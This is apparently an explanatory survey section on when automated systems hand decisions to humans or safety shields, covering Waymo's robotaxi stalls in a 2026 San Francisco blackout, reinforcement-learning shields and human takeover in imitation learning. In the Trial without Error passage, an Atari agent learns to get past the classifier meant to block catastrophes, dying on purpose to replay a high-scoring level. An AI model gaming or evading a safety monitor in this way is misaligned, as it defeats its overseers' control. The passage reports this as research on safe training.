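Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. In some cases, a car also requested confirmation from a human helper that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The checks had worked well in smaller outages.

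### What happened on 20 December

The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also covers the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
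| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation that caused the outage find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
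| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the CPUC's definition of a stop that the car cannot end without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to move it. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total.

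Some of these stops happened away from dark signals. Waymo notes that some may have resulted from heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine waits behind a stationary vehicle. It also argues that nobody can be certain a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. The number of stops is easy to misread as the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), for instance, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

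The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

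The SFMTA is careful about how much of the disruption it attributes to Waymo, because the city keeps its records to run services, not to evaluate driverless cars, and the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars. The agency also believes its counts are too low, because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork.

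The timing suggests that the backlog of requests was only part of the problem. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged. The ambulance was delayed during the surge, but neither filing shows whether the car that blocked it was waiting for a confirmation. Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, because cars already out still had to park or return to a depot.

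### Why cheap requests became expensive

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose ten helpers look after 300 cars and each answer takes 20 seconds, so the helpers can give 30 answers a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about once every 30 minutes. That makes 10 requests a minute, and nearly every car gets its answer in 20 seconds. Ten helpers would seem more than enough, because if the requests were independent of each other, more than 30 would arrive in the same minute only about once in 24 years.

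Now suppose that a blackout causes every moving car to send a request once every five minutes. The 300 cars would send 60 requests a minute, twice as many as the helpers can answer. The backlog grows until 150 cars are waiting and the 150 still moving send only 30 requests a minute, the most the helpers can answer. Each answer then takes five minutes to arrive. Most of this backlog builds up within ten minutes.

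| Each moving car asks once every | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 3 | 20 seconds |
| 12 minutes | about 10 | 25 seconds |
| 5 minutes | about 150 | 5 minutes |
| 2.5 minutes | about 225 | 7.5 minutes |

The cars' false-alarm rate at each dark intersection could have been the same as in a small outage, but hundreds of cars met dark intersections at the same time. A designer who multiplied that rate by the usual number of dark signals would therefore badly underestimate the peak load. Waymo projects how many helpers it needs by city, time of day and expected mileage, which works for ordinary variation but not for an event that makes most cars in a city request confirmation at once.

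The wait also changes where the threshold should be, because it is the harm done by asking for review in the earlier escalation rule for AI agents. If a 20-second wait is a thousandth as bad as a wrong decision to cross, the car should ask when the chance of being wrong is above 0.1%. If the wait is five minutes and the harm grows in proportion, the threshold rises to 1.5%. These figures leave out the harm to anyone stuck behind the car. The chance of a mistake may also rise in a blackout, because traffic is more disorderly, so some crossings would still be worth asking about.

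Reducing the number of requests shortens the wait far more than proportionally. In the example, if each moving car asks every 12 minutes instead of every 5, it sends 58% fewer requests, but the wait falls by more than 90%. To shorten the wait by a similar amount through hiring, the company would need about twice as many helpers, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

A real backlog can be worse than this. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free particular cars first. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, similarly called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business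 News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow answers on its first-responder hotline to the same surge in requests, the SFCTA reported. A routine question about a dark traffic light should not delay a call about a blocked ambulance. If a few helpers in the example answered only urgent calls, those callers would wait seconds, and cars with routine questions would wait somewhat longer. The hotline had been unreliable before the blackout, though. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

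Waymo's filing describes cars that wait until a helper answers their request, and it mentions no time limit. But in a car with a driver, an unanswered takeover request leads to a fallback. A waiting robotaxi could likewise pull over after 30 seconds, or treat the intersection as a four-way stop if it estimated the risk to be low enough. According to Smith, a system that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a human to resolve the situation.

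### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two changes relevant to the backlog. It can now tell cars that their region has a blackout, so they ask about dark traffic lights less often. At the March hearing, a Waymo product director said that cars informed of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at such lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights.

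The first change raises the threshold for asking only when a shared cause makes requests pile up. It should work well in a blackout that Waymo has recognised. Waymo would have had time to recognise the one on 20 December, because some traffic lights were dark five hours before the surge. Waymo needs the alert for outages that it has not yet noticed. In the example above, the backlog reaches almost its full size within ten minutes, so Waymo would have to act on an alert in much less than the 55 minutes that passed between the surge and the suspension.

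Neither change covers every event that could make many cars request help at once. The city's filing raises the possibility of an earthquake that starts fires and closes roads, which could produce a surge of different requests. A mobile network failure would cut the cars off from their helpers. Waymo designed the cars to find a safe place to pull over if they lose the connection, but this would be harder if cars across the city had to do it at the same time.

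It is also unclear how much safety the confirmations provided. Neither filing includes the best measure, which is how often helpers told a car at a dark light not to go and how often they were right. Waymo lost little by dropping the check if helpers almost always agreed with the car, but if they stopped even one dangerous crossing in a thousand, dropping it could have caused about seven dangerous crossings in a day with 7,000 crossings, assuming the cars had asked every time. Waymo's count of dark signals crossed shows that its cars could usually handle them, but not how many close calls there were.

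### When the helper is wrong

A prompt answer can also make things worse if it is wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A helper in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, at least four of them before the Waymo car.

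Here the car's cautious first response was correct, and asking for help led to a mistake, much as the critic model described earlier made some AI agents fail on runs that would have succeeded. Helpers are worth asking only if they are more reliable than the car on the cases that are difficult for it, and being good drivers in general does not guarantee this.

Waymo points to the car's ability to reject advice as a safeguard. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies that develop driverless vehicles, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on it. The safeguard probably works better when the car can check the advice with its own sensors. If a helper suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the conflict. If the car requests help because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has little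 basis for overruling the answer. Getting a second opinion would do little harm in such a case, because the car would just be waiting for a bus to finish loading.

Another question in the report is whether the helper had a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the error.

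Remote assistance can't correct mistakes that a car makes without asking for help. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The reported reasons do not mention remote assistance. If the cars drove in without asking for help, those were misses, and more helpers would not have prevented them.

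### Staffing and rules since the blackout

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, the company had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 70 were free and each answer took 20 seconds, 829 cars each asking once every four minutes could keep them fully occupied. But the helpers also serve other cities, and each can answer only the kinds of question they have trained for.

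The ratio may have changed since then, because Waymo has expanded from six US cities to 15. At the March hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of helpers to cars or say when it would increase its capacity. All seven companies in the Senate office's report refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge the helpers could handle.

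At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed the total number of stops, but not how long each one lasted or where it happened. The SFMTA asked the CPUC to make such data public and to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size.

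The commission has not yet proposed rules on either request. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (CPUC, 2026), published on 4 September 2026, covers permits, exemptions, airports and the disclosure of where and when driverless cars operate. Its list of issues does not include stoppages or remote assistance, though the proceeding remains open, and the commission could vote on the proposal from 8 October. In August, the commission approved Waymo's expansion across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

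Under California's AB 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, emergency officials near a driverless car must be able to reach a remote human within 30 seconds, and that person must be able to immobilise the car or have it moved. When officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it (California Legislature, bill analysis, 2026). Another bill, SB 1246, would set statewide standards for how remote operators and local technicians respond to emergencies. It was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly on 19 August (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026).

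To answer calls from emergency officials within the 30-second limit during a blackout, a company has to reserve some helpers for those calls or have enough to handle peak demand. The limit doesn't cover a car's request for confirmation at a dark traffic light, which could still wait much longer.

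## Safety shields in reinforcement learning

In the cases so far, an intervention affected one event and the people involved in it. In reinforcement learning, it also changes what the AI system learns.

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as a robot's position, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Over many attempts, called episodes, the agent adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. The agent has to try many actions that fail in order to find the ones that work, and some of the failed actions could break the robot or injure someone.

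A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any agent action it classifies as too risky. A human supervisor can do the same, but a shield is automatic and can check every step. A false alarm means blocking a harmless action, and a miss means letting a harmful one through.

### Blocking an action or replacing it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield, one that acts before the agent chooses and one that acts afterwards. An invented grid world shows the difference. The top row is lava, the next row is ice, and the rows below are dry floor. A robot can move up, down, left or right. On the dry floor it always moves as intended, but on the ice each move has a 10% chance of sending it up into the lava instead. The ice is a shortcut to the robot's goal.

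Suppose the robot is on the dry floor just below the ice, and the shield allows no risk at all. A shield that acts first works like this:

1. The shield reads the robot's position and works out which moves could lead to the lava.
2. It removes "up" from the list of moves and gives the agent the other three. Removing actions in this way is called masking.
3. The agent picks one of the three, the robot makes the move, and the agent learns from the reward.

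A shield that acts second leaves the list alone:

1. The agent picks from all four moves.
2. If it picks left, right or down, the shield passes the move on. If it picks up, the shield substitutes a safe move, such as right.
3. The robot makes that move, and the agent may have to learn from a reward that its own choice did not earn.

Masking works only with learning algorithms that accept a changing list of actions, while replacement works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

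A harmless action, such as stepping onto ice, can lead to harm later, so the shield has to plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields treat the environment as an opponent and block any action that could make a later violation unavoidable. In one of their examples, a 100-litre water tank has a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If no water flows out, opening the valve could add 6 litres, so the shield keeps it shut whenever the level is above 93 litres. The shield requires a model of what each action can do, but a rough model is enough if it errs on the side of caution.

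### Three threshold rules

A shield that allows no risk can restrict exploration too much, and in some environments no policy can satisfy it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore allowed a small probability of harm. They define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

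risk(s, a) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × the lowest risk achievable from s′.

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. On the ice, moving down has a 10% risk, with no further risk once the robot reaches the dry floor. Moving right has a 19% risk, because the robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the lava immediately and a 90% chance of reaching another icy square, where the safest move has a 10% risk. Moving up has a 100% risk.

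An absolute rule allows an action if

risk(s, a) ≤ θ.

A relative rule compares the action with the safest one available, and allows it if

risk(s, a) ≤ k × the lowest risk of any action in s.

The third rule, from Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compares the action with a backup policy, a cautious way of behaving that the designer already has. It allows the action if

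risk of taking a and then following the backup policy − risk of following the backup policy now ≤ η.

The table applies the three rules to the robot on the ice. The robot's backup policy is to move down and stay on the dry floor.

| Move | Risk | Absolute, θ = 15% | Relative, k = 2 | Backup, η = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 10% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Left or right | 19% | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
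| Up | 100% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In all three formulas, a larger threshold means a looser shield, but not all papers follow this convention. Jansen and colleagues use δ, which equals 1/k, so a larger δ makes their shield stricter.

The absolute rule can leave the agent with no permitted action. With θ at 5%, no move on the ice qualifies, so shields of this kind usually fall back on the safest one. The relative rule always leaves at least one action, but it is unforgiving wherever a completely safe action exists, because any multiple of zero is zero. On the dry floor, it blocks the step onto the ice however large k is. (Jansen and colleagues' introduction describes the rule as a limit on the difference between the two risks, which would allow that step at a threshold of 10 percentage points, but their formula is a ratio.)

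The backup rule measures what an intervention would achieve, much like the earlier detector, which predicted the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure. If the robot reached a square where every move had a 90% risk, a shield that switched to the backup policy whenever the risk exceeded θ would override the agent for no benefit, while the backup rule would let the agent continue.

All three rules judge one decision at a time, so small risks can add up. With θ at 20%, the shield lets the robot move right along the ice, because each move has a 19% risk if the robot leaves the ice immediately afterwards. If the robot keeps going right, its chance of landing in the lava within five moves is 41%. Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter calculation that assumes the worst possible choices afterwards, but warn that it could restrict the robot too much or leave it with no action.

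The threshold also depends on how far ahead the shield calculates risk. Over unlimited time, the chance of an accident is often 100% whatever the agent does, so Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk over the next ten steps.

### What the backup rule guarantees

Wagener and colleagues proved a limit on how much harm their rule lets through during training, whatever the agent tries:

probability of harm ≤ the backup policy's estimated risk at the start + (η + σ)/(1 − γ).

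The term σ accounts for risk estimates that are too low, and is zero if the estimates are reliably cautious. The discount factor, γ, makes each step count slightly less than the one before, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. In effect, the formula assumes that the agent uses its full allowance of extra risk on each of those steps.

If η and σ are both zero, the shielded agent's risk is no higher than the backup policy's estimated risk. But if γ is 0.99, an η of only 0.0001 can add one percentage point to the probability of harm, and an η of 0.01 can add 100 points, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The probability in the formula also gives less weight to later harm. An advantage of the guarantee is that the backup policy has to be safe only from the starting position, not from every state the agent might reach.

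Wagener and colleagues also wanted an agent that could work without the shield after training. In its training data, every intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. An agent that learns this well avoids actions that would trigger the shield. A similar limit on harm therefore applies after the designer removes the shield, with an extra term for imperfect training. In simulated robot tasks, their method caused far fewer violations during training than standard methods, and the trained policies were safe to run without interventions.

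The drawback is that the best policy might sometimes trigger the shield, in which case the agent can't learn that policy. Apart from the training error, the lost reward is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger the shield. If γ is 0.99 and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 100. A 1% chance of triggering the shield then means losing at most 2, and a 20% chance means losing at most 40. Raising η can reduce this loss, but it weakens the safety guarantee.

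### What a shielded agent does not learn

An agent never experiences the consequences of a blocked action. If the shield masks unsafe actions, the agent gets no evidence that they are bad. If the shield replaces them with safe ones, the designer has to decide what to teach the agent about the action it proposed. If the training data assign the substitute's reward to the proposed action, the agent may learn that the blocked action works well. The designer can penalise the proposed action instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

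*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested a shield that calculates risks during operation, using a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all its own apples first without crashing into itself or its opponent. The shield calculated the risk of each turn while the snake was travelling to the next crossing. It could calculate the risk 17 steps ahead in under a second, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

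Four agents trained for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and another had a strict shield (θ = 0.01) that gave no feedback about blocked actions. The other two had shields with θ at 0.01 and 0.5 respectively, and lost 100 points of reward, as much as a win earned, for every action the shield blocked. All three shielded agents collected more reward during training than the unshielded one. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

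| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| θ = 0.01, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| θ = 0.01, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| θ = 0.5, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When both played without a shield, the agent trained with a strict shield and no feedback won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. Adding penalties closed just under half of that gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that penalties taught the agents less than real crashes did because a shield penalises actions that could lead to a crash later, as well as those that cause one immediately. The looser shield with penalties helped less, probably because it flagged only the most dangerous actions.

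With the strict shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. If crashes during training are harmless, as they are in a simulator, a designer can therefore train without a shield and add one afterwards. Training without a shield also produced an agent that did much better when the shield was missing. A designer who trains a physical robot may not be able to train it this way.

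The agents in the table earned their rewards mainly by winning, which encouraged them to cut off the other snake. Könighofer and colleagues also trained more cautious agents that concentrated on apples, with similar results. In that experiment, agents earned slightly less reward during training with the shield's θ at 0.01 than at 0.5. The shield at 0.01 kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

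### Penalising interventions

A designer may want fewer interventions even if the shield will always stay on. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) studies shields that stop a robot whenever it might otherwise hit something. Sudden stops are uncomfortable for people nearby, strain the hardware and waste time.

The simplest remedy is to subtract some reward for each intervention, which in effect gives the agent a value for c, the cost of a false alarm in the expected-cost rule. Thumm and colleagues tried this in a simulation where a robot drives to buttons among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 didn't change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid triggering the shield whatever the effect on its task, and its performance dropped sharply.

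A likely reason is that the agent weighs the penalties against the reward for the whole task. If the penalties are small, the agent still gains by driving close to obstacles and letting the shield intervene. Once they exceed what it can earn near obstacles, it does better by staying away, even if it rarely reaches a button. A value between 0.01 and 0.1 might work, but the designer would have to search for it again for each new task.

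Penalties can also worsen the performance of an agent that will always have a shield. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot had to travel between two regions without hitting a moving opponent. Only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for unsafe ones found the best route. The shielded agents that received penalties learned a worse one.

Thumm and colleagues tested three alternatives to a fixed penalty:

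- **Proactive replacement** checks whether the agent's next action could lead to an emergency stop. If so, it tries random actions until it finds one that passes the check.
- **Proactive projection** moves the robot as far as it safely can towards the place where the agent's action would have taken it.
- **Constrained reinforcement learning** sets a limit on the number of interventions and adjusts the penalty automatically during training to meet it.

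In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, the shield alone stopped the arm in 2.5% of steps. Replacement and projection both reduced this to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. Constrained reinforcement learning failed to produce a policy that did the task well with fewer stops, even after extensive tuning. In the driving simulations, projection again worked well, but random replacement often couldn't find a safe action.

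These figures count only emergency stops. Replacing or adjusting an action is also an intervention, so these methods may have overruled the agent as often as before, but earlier and more gently. That is still an improvement for people near the robot, but it doesn't solve the learning problem, because the agent still doesn't experience the consequences of its own choice.

### Learned and adaptive shields

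The shields described so far need a model of the environment. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a risk estimator on recorded examples of failures and keeps updating it as the agent learns. If the estimated risk of the agent's action exceeds a threshold, ε, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. The paper measured how efficiently each method traded off successes against safety violations. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation, and three times as high on a physical robot.

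Its threshold is hard to interpret by itself, because the risk estimate gives less weight to harm further in the future. If the discount factor for risk is γ, a collision that is certain to happen in t steps counts as a risk of γ to the power t. With the threshold ε at 0.1, the recovery policy takes over ten steps before a certain collision if γ is 0.8, but only three steps before if γ is 0.5. A designer who copies the threshold from another robot therefore also has to copy the discount factor and check that the new robot can stop in the same number of steps. Wagener and colleagues add that such rules can be too cautious in states where the backup policy cannot make the robot any safer.

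Recovery RL credits the agent's proposed action with whatever happened after the recovery policy took over. Otherwise, the agent might keep proposing the same unsafe action without learning what follows from it. But the agent learns only how its proposals turn out when the recovery policy can override them.

More recent shields change as they gather data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The shield estimates a range for each probability and recalculates the risks as the agent gains experience. If the risk of an action is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. As the range narrows,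 a robust shield can safely allow more actions.

The shield may block the actions it needs data about. One of Brorholt and colleagues' methods for calculating the range uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error in an estimated probability. By that formula, it takes about 15,000 trials, all without harm, to be 95% confident that an action's risk is below 1%. An exact calculation for this case requires only about 300, but a robust shield might not allow even those. An optimistic shield would allow them, but they could cause real harm if the action turned out to be dangerous. Where harm is irreversible, the designer would have to get the data from somewhere else, such as a simulator.

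*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a shield for environments whose behaviour changes between episodes. The shield allows an action only if its predicted safety margin exceeds the required minimum by twice the current bound on prediction error. It therefore becomes stricter when predictions are poor, without anyone changing the threshold. If it can't find an action that qualifies, it samples several and takes the one with the largest margin.

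### When a shield speeds up learning

Shields can also help an agent learn. Jansen and colleagues trained agents to play Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze as it collects dots. The table shows how often the agents won over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
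| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer and collected more dots.

A few well-placed interventions may be enough. In a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues shielded a forklift only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Shielding two crossings raised the forklift's success rate during training from 16% to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

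Agents can learn faster with a shield partly because it prevents accidents that interrupt training. A Pac-Man player who keeps getting caught sees little of the maze. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' example, a robot that knocks over a carton of milk can't continue until someone has cleaned up. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields also let the agent learn about several ranked actions from a single step. Their shielded agents learned faster in grid worlds, a driving simulation and the water tank, but a shield made no difference to performance in the submarine game *Seaquest*.

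Scores during training overstate how much the agent has learned, because they measure the agent and shield together. In an earlier Snake experiment, Könighofer and colleagues' shielded agent scored high from the start, before it could have learned much. It later won 96 of 100 test games with the shield on, while an agent trained without one won 54. But these agents used only the distance to the next apple as input, so the unshielded agent could not learn to avoid the other snake.

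The same caution applies to the most recent results. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) added slippery tiles and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal past lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each slippery tile. The paper compared an unshielded agent with agents shielded at absolute thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, averaging five training runs for each. With either threshold, the agent collected high rewards early in training and seldom fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually collected reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training.

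A tenfold change in the threshold may matter little in such a grid. If each extra square of distance means the agent must slip once more to reach the lava, it reduces the risk roughly tenfold. The stricter shield may therefore have kept the agent only about one square further away.

In a second test, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of the agent being caught. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably. Conditions favoured the shield in both tests, because Pranger and Könighofer's software generated the shield's model directly from the grid, leaving almost no room for error. They did not report how the agents performed once the shield was off.

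Oh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a shield need not reduce long-run performance. If the shield is permissive enough and the designer trains and uses the agent with the same shield, the agent can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. In simulated robot tasks, their shielded agents had no safety violations during training and matched or outperformed unshielded ones.

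This is compatible with Wagener and colleagues' result, in which the lost reward depends on how often the best policy would trigger the shield, and is zero if the shield never blocks the best safe policy. It also fits the Snake results, where the shielded agents fell behind only after the shield was removed. A shield is therefore most likely to help if accidents would interrupt training, the shield rarely blocks harmless actions, and it stays on after training. An agent that learns from its own mistakes may do better if the designer plans to remove the shield, or if the shield's estimates are so cautious that it blocks the best route.

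A learned shield may not meet Oh and colleagues' conditions, because its risk estimates can be too high or too low. *FAITH* (2026) trains the shield and the agent's policy separately and includes no penalty for interventions. The agent instead adapts to the shield by training with it on. The method's proof is for a perfect shield. A learned shield only approximates one, so the proof does not guarantee that the system is safe in use.

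## Robots that hand control to a human supervisor

In interactive imitation learning, a human sometimes takes control from a robot during a task, and the robot learns from a record of what the human did. These takeovers add training data, unlike a shield, which removes it. Each takeover uses some of the human's attention, but a robot that gets too few corrections will keep making the same mistakes.

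Handing control to a human supervisor addresses a weakness of behaviour cloning, which trains a robot only on recorded demonstrations. Small errors carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. In an early remedy called DAgger, the robot acts, and an expert then gives the right action for every situation it reached. This takes a lot of the expert's time, so later methods use the expert for only some situations and need a threshold for choosing them.

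The expected-cost rule can include the value of learning. Let v be the value of a correction as training data, and suppose it is the same whether or not the robot was about to fail. Intervening then pays when

q > (c − v) / (c + L).

If a failure is nine times as bad as a needless takeover, and the robot learns nothing from the human's correction, it should hand over control when its chance of failure exceeds 10%. This threshold falls to 5% if the benefit of a correction is half the harm of a needless takeover, and to zero if the two are equal. The robot usually learns less from each correction as it improves, so the threshold should rise during training.

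### Copying a human's decisions to block

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a reinforcement learning agent could learn Atari games without causing a catastrophe, meaning an outcome they had ruled out in advance. For about 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. A classifier then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over the blocking while the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

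| Game | Catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without any oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, it died about 50 times per 10,000 frames.

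The classifier scored each action and blocked those above a cut-off. Saunders and colleagues' method starts with a very low cut-off, which blocks many harmless actions, and raises it until the agent can learn the game. This prioritizes avoiding misses and needs no estimate of c or L, because users can tell from the agent's progress when false alarms are few enough.

The method failed in Road Runner because the agent could score more points by getting past the classifier. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat the first level, where more points were available than on the second. An early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to do it by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death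 rate by a factor of 20. A cut-off that catches every catastrophe in past data can still miss new kinds, which a learning agent may find.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

The safer an agent is, the longer a human has to watch it to collect enough examples to train a classifier for its remaining mistakes. In Pong, the classifier needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The agent attempted one every 166 frames and the human took 0.8 seconds per frame, so collecting the examples comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

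### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

If a robot uses the same threshold to call a human and to take control back, control switches back and forth when the score hovers around that threshold. Switching is tiring and slow because the human has to stop other work and find out what the robot is doing.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measured the burden on the human as

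burden = s × number of switches + number of human actions,

where s is how long one switch takes, counted in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, while two takeovers of ten actions involve only four. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second, although the human performs 20 actions in both.

Their algorithm builds on SafeDAgger, which calls the human when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the human's, and returns control when the predicted difference is small again. LazyDAgger works as follows:

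1. The robot learns from demonstrations, and a classifier learns to predict when its action would differ from the human's by more than a calling threshold.
2. The robot acts until the classifier predicts a difference above that threshold, then calls the human.
3. While the human is in control, the system records each human action and compares it with what the robot would have done. During training, it also adds small random changes to the human's actions so that the robot sees more varied situations.
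4. The robot takes control back when the actual difference falls below a returning threshold, which can be lower than the calling one.
5. The robot and the classifier retrain on the new data.

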